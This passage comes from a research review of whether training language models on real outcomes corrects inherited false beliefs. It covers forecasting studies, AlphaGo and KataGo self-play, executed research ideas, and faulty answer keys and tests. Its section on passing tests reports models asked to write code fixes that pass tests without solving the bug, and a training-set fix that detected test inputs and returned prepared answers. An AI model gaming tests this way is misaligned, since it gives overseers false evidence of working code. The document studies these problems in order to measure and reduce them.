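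A penalty for drifting from the base model also changes the target, because it pulls each forecast towards the base model's forecast, even where the base model's forecast rests on an inherited error. The comparison of scoring rules did not use this penalty.

### Better calibration or fewer false beliefs

A model can become better calibrated while keeping a false belief. Suppose it assumes that governments usually meet the deadlines they announce, and forecasts an 80% chance of this when they meet only 40%. Training could teach it that governments often miss deadlines, or it could teach it to lower all its forecasts, which would improve its score on these questions without changing the assumption. Researchers could tell the two apart by using deadline questions as diagnostic items and similar questions without deadlines as neighbour items. None of these forecasting studies did this or tracked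 any other specific false belief through training.

Their results show improvement mostly in calibration. In the comparison of scoring rules, four of the five versions cut the calibration error by about half or more, but ranking improved only from 0.725 to between 0.735 and 0.751. Just 28.5% of the test events happened, and the trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one. They may have partly learned that most events in such questions don't happen. Someone who knew only that rate and forecast 28.5% every time would score 0.204, not far behind the untrained model's 0.186.

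OpenForecaster8B's calibration also improved on SimpleQA and two other tests of knowledge and reasoning, none of which involve future events. This suggests a general change in how the model states its confidence, which does not necessarily change its answers.

*ALPHABET* offers better evidence that training changed more than confidence, because rescaling a model's probabilities would not change which outcome it gives the highest probability. To find the source of the gain, Ye and colleagues gave the trained and untrained models the same articles, and the trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 better. Replacing the articles the untrained model had found with those the trained model had found improved scores by only 0.011 to 0.016 with either model.

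Even without articles, the trained model scored 0.035 better than the untrained model, so more than half of its advantage when given articles did not depend on them. The untrained model scored 0.801, worse than giving every outcome the same probability, while the trained model scored 0.765. Much of that difference could be because the trained model was less overconfident.

Outcome training may also make a model's errors less like those of other models. According to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026), the forecasting developer Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions. Its score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models, on a scale where always saying 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made similar forecasts, while the trained model's forecasts differed from theirs. The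 best combination of five forecasts included two from the trained model. This is consistent with events correcting errors that models share, but the differences in forecasts don't show which beliefs changed, if any.

### Lucky outcomes

The right forecast for rolling a six is one in six, but if a six comes up, a model that said 100% gets the highest reward. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested how much such luck hinders learning. He took school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 and randomly replaced each answer with 0 or 100, with the true answer as the percentage chance of getting 100. In one run, a small model trained on these labels came close to one trained on the true answers. In another, it was closer to a model rewarded only for the right format.

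Levy therefore prefers to train on market prices. A price of 60 cents for a bet that pays a dollar gives the model a target of 60% without the noise of a single outcome. But a price combines the judgements of the people betting, so a false belief that most traders share becomes part of the target. Lee, Yang and colleagues argue in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) that prices are better targets when few similar events exist, and outcomes are better when there are many.

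If $N$ independent events each have a 60% chance of happening, the fraction that happen estimates that chance with an expected squared error of $0.24/N$. If traders price every event at 70%, the squared error of their price is 0.01, however many events there are. The fraction is therefore the more accurate estimate, on average, when there are more than 24 events.

Training on outcomes can also reward bad reasoning when a forecast is right by luck. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 attempts by AI agents to forecast 30 Polymarket questions. Attempts with reasoning errors predicted the right outcome about as often as those without. The researchers therefore trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on an AI judge's scores for the model's searches, evidence and reasoning, and never told the judge the outcomes.

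On 126 Polymarket questions, the model's Brier score fell from 0.221 to 0.147, compared with 0.205 for GPT-5.5 and 0.134 for human forecasters. Most of that gain came from better note-keeping and from imitating examples, which had already brought the score to 0.162. On a second benchmark, though, training on the judge's marks accounted for nearly all of the improvement, from 0.192 to 0.151. Good forecasting evidently doesn't require a reward based on outcomes. The main comparison doesn't include the same model trained on outcomes, so it doesn't show which reward is better. A judge that shares a false assumption with the model could also give high marks to a careful argument based on that assumption.

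A model that trains on the same question more than once can remember the outcome, and even a proper scoring rule then rewards a forecast of 0 or 1. The 2025 Polymarket study used each question only once, in date order, because further passes led to severe overfitting. Lee and colleagues warn that such extreme forecasts probably mean the model has stopped searching and reasoning properly.

### Answers that leak from the future

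A question about a past event tests forecasting only if the model can neither find nor remember the answer. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives the example of a model that reads a 2021 statement by the US Federal Reserve. The model may remember that inflation then rose, rather than infer it from the statement. Rewarding the correct forecast would then reward memory and leave any false belief about the causes of inflation uncorrected.

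The official cutoff date of a model's training data is weak evidence that the data contains no later events. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, report that a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 gave the correct date of a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents that November when the prompt gave a later cutoff. They note that it may have guessed. For Qwen3, Chandak and colleagues found no official cutoff, only a release date in April 2025. *Future-as-Label* tested a Qwen3 model on forecasts dated from February 2025 onwards, so some answers could have been in its training data, but the untrained model's score of 0.247 suggests that it had memorized few of them. *ALPHABET* avoided the problem by training only on events after the model's release.

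Search engines can also leak later information, even when results are limited by date. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the city's virology institute still appeared prominently, though it became famous only with the pandemic. The choice of questions can also give the answer away. If someone in 2025 compiles a set of resolved questions and includes whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100, the answer must be no, because a yes could not have resolved until 2026, when she would have turned 100.

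More than 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues had selected for training contained the answer in their text. A model trained on unfiltered questions became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for leaked answers.

Questions about the real future avoid these leaks, but their answers can take weeks or months to arrive. Developers who want quick feedback can only use questions about events in the short period between the end of a model's training data and the present. Lee and colleagues point out that a model trained on economic forecasts from a boom may do badly in a downturn. Outcome training would then have taught the model a new false belief, even though every answer it trained on was correct.

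### Who writes the questions and settles the answers

Scoring forecasts doesn't penalize a false belief if no question depends on it. According to Paleka and colleagues, Polymarket's questions lean towards cryptocurrency prices and sport, while users of the site Manifold ask many personal questions, such as whether they will go to the gym. In one version of the benchmark ForecastBench, 3,220 of 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflicts.

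Language models can write questions on a wider range of subjects, but the text they work from may already contain the answers. For OpenForecaster8B, DeepSeek-v3 wrote questions from news articles that already reported what had happened. A second model checked them and removed clues to the answers, and the researchers kept only 7% of about 745,000 questions. News also covers what happened more than what didn't. Paleka and colleagues cite a generated question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Hardly anyone would ask that unless it had happened. *Future-as-Label* reduces this problem by using only news published before the forecast to generate each question.

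Someone must also define what counts as the event. One question in the comparison of scoring rules asks whether Russia and Ukraine will sign a ceasefire before March 2026. A yes requires a written agreement signed by both governments, so an informal halt to the fighting counts as a no. A model that correctly predicted the fighting would stop could lose reward for answering yes. The model is therefore partly learning how question writers define events.

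*Future-as-Label* used Gemini-2.5-Flash to determine from later news what had happened. Gemini was given information that the forecasting model lacked and was not shown the forecasts, which makes it more independent than a judge comparing two answers. Its output still depended on what journalists reported. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% for a similar automatic method, and note that Polymarket has settled some questions wrongly or controversially.

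Random errors of this size mostly affect forecasts of rare events. If 3% of the labels are reversed, an event with a true chance of 1% appears to happen 3.9% of the time, and the model scores best by forecasting 3.9%. An error that many news reports share would do more harm, because it would push the labels for all related questions in the same direction.

*Future-as-Label* also discarded questions that Gemini could not settle with high confidence. That makes the labels more accurate, but it removes many disputed questions, such as whether a policy worked, and people may hold false beliefs about these for years.

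## Games, laboratory results and executed research ideas

Forecasters have to wait for events, but a system that plays games, runs programs or orders laboratory tests can produce its own outcomes to learn from. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI systems need this kind of learning to go beyond what people already know. This is the best-known general argument for outcome training, and it relies partly on the history of computer Go, to which Silver contributed.

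### The argument for learning from experience

Silver and Sutton point out that an expert who scores a health assistant's advice, or a proposed experiment, usually does so before anyone has tried it, which they call prejudgement. If raters underestimate a strategy, they give it a low score, and training steers the model away from it. The raters' understanding then becomes "an impenetrable ceiling" on the model's performance. A reward based on consequences, such as a resting heart rate, an exam result or the strength of a new material, can favour a strategy that nobody expected to work.

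Silver and Sutton apply the same reasoning to inherited errors. A model trained on human thought and expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on those from 300 years ago might have explained them in Newton's terms. People moved past each of these views by testing it against the world, and Silver and Sutton expect that a model would have to do the same.

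They count a user's report that a cake tasted good as experience, because the user has eaten the cake. They count an answer key written by experts as human data, even if a program checks answers against it. By this standard, the hindsight ratings in the shopping experiment were closer to learning from experience than much of RLVR is.

Raters' judgement probably limits preference training less strictly than has been argued. People can often recognise a better answer than they could have written, and a trained model can outperform its judge when the judge's errors are scattered. Majority-vote training, for example, corrected some answers the majority had got wrong. The argument for a limit is much stronger for errors that most raters share.

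A reward based on consequences also works only if the model tries the better strategy at least occasionally and somebody chooses a measurement that reflects what people want. Silver and Sutton suggest letting users' feedback adjust which measurements count. This reintroduces human judgement at a different point.

### Go with and without human games

DeepMind's Go programs offer a rare comparison between systems that started from human play and one that did not. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated four of them on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

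| Program | Starting point | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Human expert moves | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Human expert moves | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human expert moves | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Random play | 5,185 |

The first three programs learned to predict experts' moves and then improved by playing against themselves. AlphaGo Zero only played against itself. Its neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and an estimate $v$ of who will win. A search then explores likely continuations and produces better move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, which the program uses to choose its moves. At the end of the game, the rules give the result $z$, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training minimises

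$$(z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term moves the estimate towards the actual result, the second moves the network's choices towards those of the search, and the last keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, credited its strength mainly to the new training algorithm, which was not limited by human knowledge. But AlphaGo Zero also had a better network, so the score does not isolate the effect of training without human games. In a separate test with fixed training data, Silver and colleagues found that a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and that merging AlphaGo's two networks into one added about 600 more.

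A fairer comparison is between AlphaGo Zero and a network of the same design trained to imitate human players. The imitation network predicted experts' moves better, with 60.4% accuracy on its test set, but AlphaGo Zero could beat it after less than 24 hours of training. Predicting experts' moves and winning games are evidently different skills. However, this compares learning from results with imitation rather than preference training, and the imitation network was not trained further through play, which might have corrected its habits.

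AlphaGo Master started from human moves and then trained with the same reinforcement learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero. It won all 60 of its online games against top professionals, so learning from results took it well beyond the players it had first imitated. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, then beat it by 89 games to 11. Leftover human habits may have held AlphaGo Master back, but so may its hand-designed features, and the match result is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

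AlphaGo Zero had no inherited human errors to correct, although it is often cited as proof that training on outcomes corrects them. It began with the rules and the symmetry of the board, discovered several standard corner sequences by itself, and later came to prefer variations that professionals had not known. This shows that a system can become superhuman without inheriting anything from human play. AlphaGo Master is a better comparison for a language model because both start from human data, but Silver and colleagues measured its overall strength and did not track particular human misjudgements through its training.

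### Blind spots in self-play

Learning from results can also produce serious errors. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns mainly by playing against itself. This opponent won more than 97% of games against a version of KataGo stronger than the best human players, even though amateurs could easily beat the opponent.

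The adversary wins by luring KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the method from game records and, without a computer's help, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

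Human players see this danger easily, so KataGo is unlikely to have inherited the error from them. Self-play is a plausible explanation. Both sides use the same network, so if it rates a vulnerable ring as safe, neither side attacks the ring. The ring's owner then doesn't lose the game because of the error, and training has nothing to correct, even though every game's result is accurate.

KataGo's developer changed its training so that a small share of games started from positions with such rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) that this protected KataGo against the original attacker but not against new versions of it. One new version won 56% of games against the May 2024 KataGo, even when KataGo searched very deeply. The researchers then alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. A new attacker,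 trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train KataGo, beat the resulting KataGo in 81% of games at a moderate search depth.

KataGo had apparently learned to handle the rings it had seen without learning the general principle. Similarly, correcting the "at most" misreading on a narrow set of tasks taught the model a replacement rule. Tseng and colleagues also tried a different type of neural network, which was also vulnerable, and they consider self-play a likely remaining cause.

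### Research ideas before and after testing

Some direct evidence supports Silver and Sutton's claim that experts misjudge untested ideas. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) took 43 ideas for research on language models, 24 from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 from human experts. Experts had already rated the written proposals. The team randomly assigned each idea to a researcher, who spent an average of about 100 hours carrying it out and writing a short paper. Other experts then rated the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

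| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before and after | AI ideas, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 → 4.9 | 5.8 → 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 → 4.5 | 5.7 → 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 → 4.8 | 6.0 → 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 → 4.0 | 5.4 → 3.4 |

After testing, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The human ideas ended slightly ahead, though that lead could be due to chance. A model trained on the ratings from before testing would have learned to write proposals like the AI system's, which looked clearly better at that stage.

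One reason for the drop is that the first reviewers often assumed the proposed method would work. The second group saw the results and also noticed missing comparisons and weak experiments. To save time and money, the researchers replaced the planned human-participant studies for six AI ideas with automatic evaluations, but leaving out those ideas did not change the conclusion.

The early ratings were also poor predictors of which AI ideas would do best, with a correlation of only 0.17 between expected and later effectiveness. With 24 ideas, however, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.25 and 0.54, so early ratings may still have some value. The later scores are also human judgements, but the judges had seen a result by then, as in the informed version of preference training.

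### Training on executed ideas

In a follow-up, *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) used experimental results as the reward. They built a system that turns a written idea into code, runs the experiment and returns a score. They then used GRPO to train Qwen3-30B to propose ideas for two problems. The first was to improve a method for training a small model in mathematics, where the reward was the small model's accuracy. The second was to make a small language model learn more from 25 minutes of pretraining, where the reward was 1 divided by its final loss. Ideas that failed to run earned 0.

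The average reward for an idea rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds on the mathematics problem, and from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds on the pretraining problem. The best idea in each round showed no clear improvement on either problem.

Even the gain in the average may have come from more ideas running rather than from better ideas. The original mathematics method scored 0.480, well above the average at the end of training. If every idea that ran had only matched this score, an increase in the share that ran from 53% to 71% would have produced the same gain. Other results also suggest this explanation. Ideas that followed longer reasoning ran less often, and the model's reasoning became much shorter during training. On the pretraining problem, two simple ideas made up 51 of the 128 proposals at the start and 119 at the end.

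The team also tested a method that does not change the model's weights. They put the results of earlier ideas into the prompt and asked for new ideas, some combining past successes and some deliberately different from earlier attempts. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, this produced a method that reached 69.4% on the mathematics problem, compared with 48.0% for the original. The winning idea dropped parts of the standard GRPO objective that did more harm than good in this setting. The model's later proposals built on an execution result that had contradicted common practice.

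However, Claude is a much stronger model than Qwen3-30B, so this does not show that prompts work better than training. Si and colleagues did not test whether the best ideas work on other data or at a larger scale.

Training can improve the best result if that is its aim. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, trained gpt-oss-120b on one problem at a time and kept only the best solution it found. Instead of the average reward, their method maximises

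$$J_\beta = \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big]$$

where $R$ is the reward of a solution and a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to the best ones. Suppose a safe idea always earns 0.5, while a risky one earns 0.9 a tenth of the time and otherwise nothing. The average favours the safe idea, by 0.5 to 0.09. With $\beta = 10$, $J_\beta$ is 5.0 for the safe idea and 6.7 for the risky one, so training favours the risk. The method also starts many attempts from earlier solutions that did well.

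The method set new records on almost every problem tested. On one type of graphics processor, it cut a program's running time to 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human result. In a past programming contest, it narrowly beat the best human score, with 567,062 points to 566,997. This suggests that the other study failed to improve its best ideas because of ordinary GRPO rather than outcome rewards, although the two studies used different models and problems. A record does not show whether training corrected a false belief in the model, and training on a single problem is not meant to improve the model's answers to others.

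### Learning from laboratory measurements

Laboratory work would test inherited beliefs about the physical world more directly than code can. Some systems in biology and chemistry propose hypotheses that researchers then test in a laboratory. The 2025 study by Si and colleagues cites two, Robin and an AI co-scientist. These tests can show that a hypothesis is wrong, but putting the result in a prompt corrects the model only for that conversation, unless developers also train on it.

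Existing biological data can also provide a reward without a new experiment. For one problem, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had a model write analysis programs to remove noise from single-cell measurements, and based the reward on the programs' numerical error. This trains the model on a scientific score, but the model cannot choose an experiment to test its own assumptions.

Training on physical results is now its own research subject. ICML's *RLxF* describes a 2026 workshop on "world feedback", which includes biological and health indicators, energy use and market responses. The organisers ask how to learn from signals that are noisy, delayed or only partly observed. Talebi (2026), in *[CFP] NeurIPS 2026 Workshop on Reinforcement Learning for Experimental Sciences (RL4XS)*, announces another workshop, on 12 December, about using reinforcement learning to run real experiments.

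Noise is the easiest of these problems to quantify. Suppose one material is stronger than another by half the standard deviation of a single measurement, and the noise is normally distributed. Measuring each material once puts them in the right order 64% of the time, less often than a rater who is right 70% of the time. Reaching 95% takes 22 measurements of each. Repeating measurements does not correct for a biased instrument, such as one that reacts to a sample's colour as well as to the substance it is meant to detect.

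Slow experiments limit how often a model can be corrected. A laboratory that completes 100 tests a day would need almost 800 years to match the 29 million games that AlphaGo Zero played in 40 days. At the same rate, testing the 320,000 answers sampled in each GRPO run that repaired planted mistakes in school mathematics would take almost nine years. Correcting a belief that the model rarely contradicts would take longer still. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that drug trials cannot finish overnight, and suggest that such delays may naturally slow AI self-improvement.

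Executing research ideas can take a lot of money or computing time even without a laboratory. In the 2025 study, executing one idea cost roughly \$2,700, with researchers earning \$20 an hour plus a \$600 bonus, while a review cost \$50. In the 2026 study, each pretraining idea ran on eight graphics processors for up to 25 minutes, so a round of 128 ideas could use more than 400 processor-hours.

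Results also depend on which model implements the idea. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet implemented its own ideas for the mathematics problem, 84% ran successfully, compared with 42% when GPT-5 implemented the same ideas. If a failed run receives a reward of 0, a good idea that is hard to program looks the same as a bad one, and training will tend to favour simple ideas.

### Simulators as substitutes

A simulator can replace slow or expensive tests with calculations. In Go, this loses no accuracy because the program follows the exact rules of the game. Simulators of the physical world, however, rely on people's assumptions about how it works, and can reward a model for sharing any that are false. Silver and Sutton count a materials simulator as a source of grounded rewards, but it fits their argument only as far as its predictions have been tested against real materials.

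Engineers have well-developed simulators for some tasks. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes Alpha-RTL, which uses feedback from chip-design software to keep training a model while the model designs a circuit. According to the survey, such rewards are stronger than agreement among a model's own answers, but they require more computation and access to the right tools.

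Searching for the highest simulated score also tends to select materials that the simulator overrates. If the simulator's errors vary as much as the materials' true strengths, and both follow normal distributions, materials it rates 20 units above average will typically be only about 10 units above average. Developers can reduce this problem by making and measuring some of the top candidates, then using the results to correct the simulator. Silver and Sutton propose a similar approach, in which an agent learns a model of the world and updates it whenever a prediction turns out wrong.

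A language model can predict, with limited accuracy, which of two research ideas will work better before either is tested. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a system that combines a search for relevant papers with a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on 6,000 pairs of past ideas and their results. Given two unpublished ideas, the system picked the better one 63.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That may be accurate enough to decide which experiments to run first, since the experiments can still reveal its mistakes. If developers skipped the experiments and used the system's predictions as the reward, the model they were training would learn the system's mistakes.

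## Answer keys and tests that carry their authors' mistakes

In most outcome training, a program compares the model's answer with a key or runs the model's code against tests. People or other models write the keys and tests, and if those writers share the model's misconception, training on "verifiable" rewards reinforces it.

Mistakes can enter a test at any stage, including the choice of cases. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found a sampling program that fails on skewed distributions but passes its test, which covers only the standard bell curve. A task description can also omit something its tests require. According to *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, some tests in a widely used set of programming tasks require the exact class names that the original programmers chose, so a solver has to guess them.

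The answer key can be wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, had to correct 62% of 600 examples from one training set. Even with a correct key, the checker can misjudge an answer. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, found mathematics checkers that accept an expression but reject the same expression when a full stop follows it. Another checker had such a wide tolerance that it accepted 10,001 when the answer was 10,000.

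### Wrong answer keys

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and in about 20% of PRM800K's labels, which mark steps of mathematical solutions as right or wrong. An audit of five sets of formal proof problems produced 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove.

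Audits can remove many of these errors. In *VeRA* (2026), 566 of 2,299 generated mathematics questions failed a first expert audit, and repairs saved 454 of them. Some disputes remain even after careful checking. *Theoria* (2026) reports that its checking system approved 105 answers on a question set that had already been verified, and that 9 of these answers differed from the key but were all defensible.

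To measure the damage from wrong keys, Zhu and Kang used answers to mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had given and that had been marked incorrect. The team that ran the earlier random-reward experiments had collected these answers and reported that training on them came within 5% of training on correct ones. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the answers marked incorrect were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the key listed only one, and in other cases the checker had missed an equivalent form.

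They removed those problems and trained the same model on the remaining 12,769, all of which had wrong answer keys. It scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than a model trained on correct keys, and no higher than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The drop in score grew with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%.

The model received 149% more reward from the wrong answer keys than from the correct ones, because it already tended to give those wrong answers. When it had several attempts at each problem, it also solved fewer problems than before training. This resembles training on an answer key that contains the model's own misconceptions, although Zhu and Kang did not separate inherited errors from other mistakes.

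Human errors in answer keys were similarly harmful. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, which pairs questions in English with database queries meant to answer them. They corrected 372 of the examples, with a second person checking each correction, and trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on both the original and corrected sets. On a separately corrected test, accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% higher after training on the corrected set. An algorithm designed to compensate for noisy rewards did not consistently help.

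### Why studies of noisy rewards disagree

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, reached a much more optimistic conclusion. They trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems and reversed every test result for all of the model's attempts at a random share of the problems. Reversing the results for 20% of problems lowered performance by less than one percentage point on average, though the uncertainty allows a loss of nearly three. Reversing 30% lowered it by about two points, and reversing 40% lowered it substantially.

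Those reversals were random and changed each time a problem came up, so they mostly cancelled out. But a wrong answer key rewards the same wrong answer every time. Plesner and colleagues note that their experiment did not model persistent errors like these, so the two results are compatible.

The harm done by even random errors depends on how they are grouped and which model is being trained, so no single error rate is safe for every model and task. Reversing 10% of individual test results lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.854, while reversing the results of 10% of whole groups lowered it only to 0.891. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a Qwen model still learned well with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, but a Llama model collapsed at 30%.

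### Checkers that reject right answers or accept wrong ones

Two rates describe how often a checker errs: the share of wrong answers it accepts, $\rho^+$, and the share of right answers it rejects, $\rho^-$. If its errors are otherwise random, an answer's expected reward is

$$\rho^+ + J\,r^*, \qquad J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

where $r^*$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. As with random reversals, group-relative training removes the first term, and $J$ is the share of the true signal that remains. At zero the model learns nothing, and below zero training favours wrong answers.

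Gupta and Joshi report these error rates from several studies:

| Checker | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language model, MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| Reward model, mathematics | 39.2% | 2.0% |
| Weak AI judge, medical rubrics | 6.8% | 10.3% |
| Weak AI judge, science rubrics | 4.4% | 19.8% |

$J$ is about 0.90 for the first row and 0.50 for the second. Wrong acceptances tend to do more harm than $J$ alone implies. In a programming experiment with $J$ fixed at 0.3, models scored 14.6 when most of the checker's errors were wrong acceptances, 16.0 when most were wrong rejections, and 20.8 with a correct checker.

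Checkers with fixed rules err mostly by rejecting correct answers. Xin rewrote thousands of correct answers in ways that could not change their meaning, then ran them through four common checkers. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, and two configurations of the same software disagreed on about half of them. Real answers do not contain these variations in equal proportions, so the figures do not measure how often each checker errs in training. But an audit cited by Gupta and Joshi found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct.

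Wrong rejections matter most when right answers are rare. If a model gives the right answer despite its misconception in only one of eight attempts, and the checker rejects that answer because of a full stop, all eight attempts receive no reward and training doesn't correct the misconception. According to *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), rule-based checkers reject more correct answers as models get stronger.

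One remedy is to have a small language model recheck only the answers that the rules reject. In a study cited by Gupta and Joshi, this raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. But a checker's accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to how useful it will be. Another checker was far more accurate than the standard rules but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

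A checker that tolerates too much error can stop a model from learning. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on sums of decimal numbers and accepted any answer within a set percentage of the true one. By about step 50, the checker was accepting nearly all of the models' wrong answers, and progress stalled. Accepting errors on only one side of the true answer was stricter but gave worse results. It probably teaches a model to overestimate or underestimate.

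### Tests that pass faulty programs

SWE-bench Verified consists of reported bugs in real software, and a fix counts as correct if it passes the tests. Rajan had AI models try to write fixes that pass the tests without solving the problem, then ran each one alongside the official fix to compare their behavior. Claude Sonnet 4 produced a passing fix that behaved differently from the official one on 22.4% of 49 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%. Some of these differences may be harmless. The rates were 8.2% and 21.8% when counting only differences on an input that the bug report describes.

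Real training data also contain wrong fixes that pass the tests. Rajan examined 873 fixes from the training data for SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding model whose developers had kept only fixes that passed the tests. An AI reviewer judged 6.9% of them wrong, and a second reviewer's verdicts put the range at 6.4–10.5%. One wrong fix checked for the random numbers used in the tests and returned answers from a prepared table. In a newer dataset from Nvidia, the share of wrong fixes was 2.3%.

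Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken too.

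Weak tests may do less damage in training than these rates suggest. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 basic Python problems, one with the original tests (about three per problem) and the other with about a hundred generated tests per problem. After 400 steps, the version trained with the stronger tests was only 0.2 percentage points better on new problems.

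The weak tests did reward wrong programs, since about half of the programs that passed them but failed the stronger tests contained real bugs. The untrained model already wrote programs with the same wrong outputs, and such programs did not earn a larger share of the rewards as training went on. The weak tests therefore seem to have rewarded errors the model already had, without teaching it to exploit the tests. But the stronger tests barely improved the average either, and longer training or larger models could give a different result.

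Developers can find many of the weak tests before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. This count predicted where training would reward wrong programs, with a correlation of 0.80. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst test suites removes about half of the wrongly rewarded programs.

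### Tests and programs with the same author

A model that misunderstands a task may write tests with the same misunderstanding. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) collected faulty programs by five models and had the models write tests for them. Tests written after the faulty code detected 14% of the faults, while tests written independently of it detected 25%. Asking the models to reason step by step made no apparent difference. The "at most" experiment by Chauhan and colleagues is the extreme case, because the model's own program confirmed its misreading every time they could check.

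Using separate authors reduces shared mistakes but doesn't eliminate them. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested independently written versions of the same program. The versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers who learned from the same materials tend to misread a specification in the same way.

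Programs written by models also don't fail independently. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and Vieira (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared programs from twelve models. A majority vote of three or five programs gave only 43–44% of the gain in reliability that independent failures would have allowed. The figure fell below 30% when one model wrote all the programs.

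New tests need checking as well. When Rajan had a model write tests to catch wrong fixes, 61.9% of the tests with a clear result also rejected the official fix. Among tests that could be checked by running them, an AI judge was right about only half of those it approved. Rajan then kept a test only if the official fix passed it and the wrong fix failed it. This produced usable tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in one training set. The method treats the official fix as the answer key, so it cannot catch a mistake in that fix.

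### Insecure code that passes its tests

An insecure coding habit that a model inherits can survive accurate tests. Many published examples insert whatever the user types directly into a database command, and a model can learn this method from them. If a program looks up customers this way, it works for ordinary names, but a name that contains database code can change the command. The safe method passes the name separately, so the database never treats it as code.

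An ordinary name is like a neighbour item in the rounding experiment, because both methods give the right result. Only a malicious name shows which program is safe. If every test uses an ordinary name, both programs receive full reward, so training does not favour the safe one.

Training can even make the unsafe method more common if the safe code is harder to write. Suppose a model uses each method in half of its attempts, and the safe attempts pass the tests 80% of the time while the unsafe ones pass 90%. The average reward is 0.85 and its standard deviation is about 0.36, so in a large group the safe attempts get an average advantage of −0.14 and the unsafe ones +0.14. A rater who understands security could do better than the tests here by preferring the safe program when both pass.

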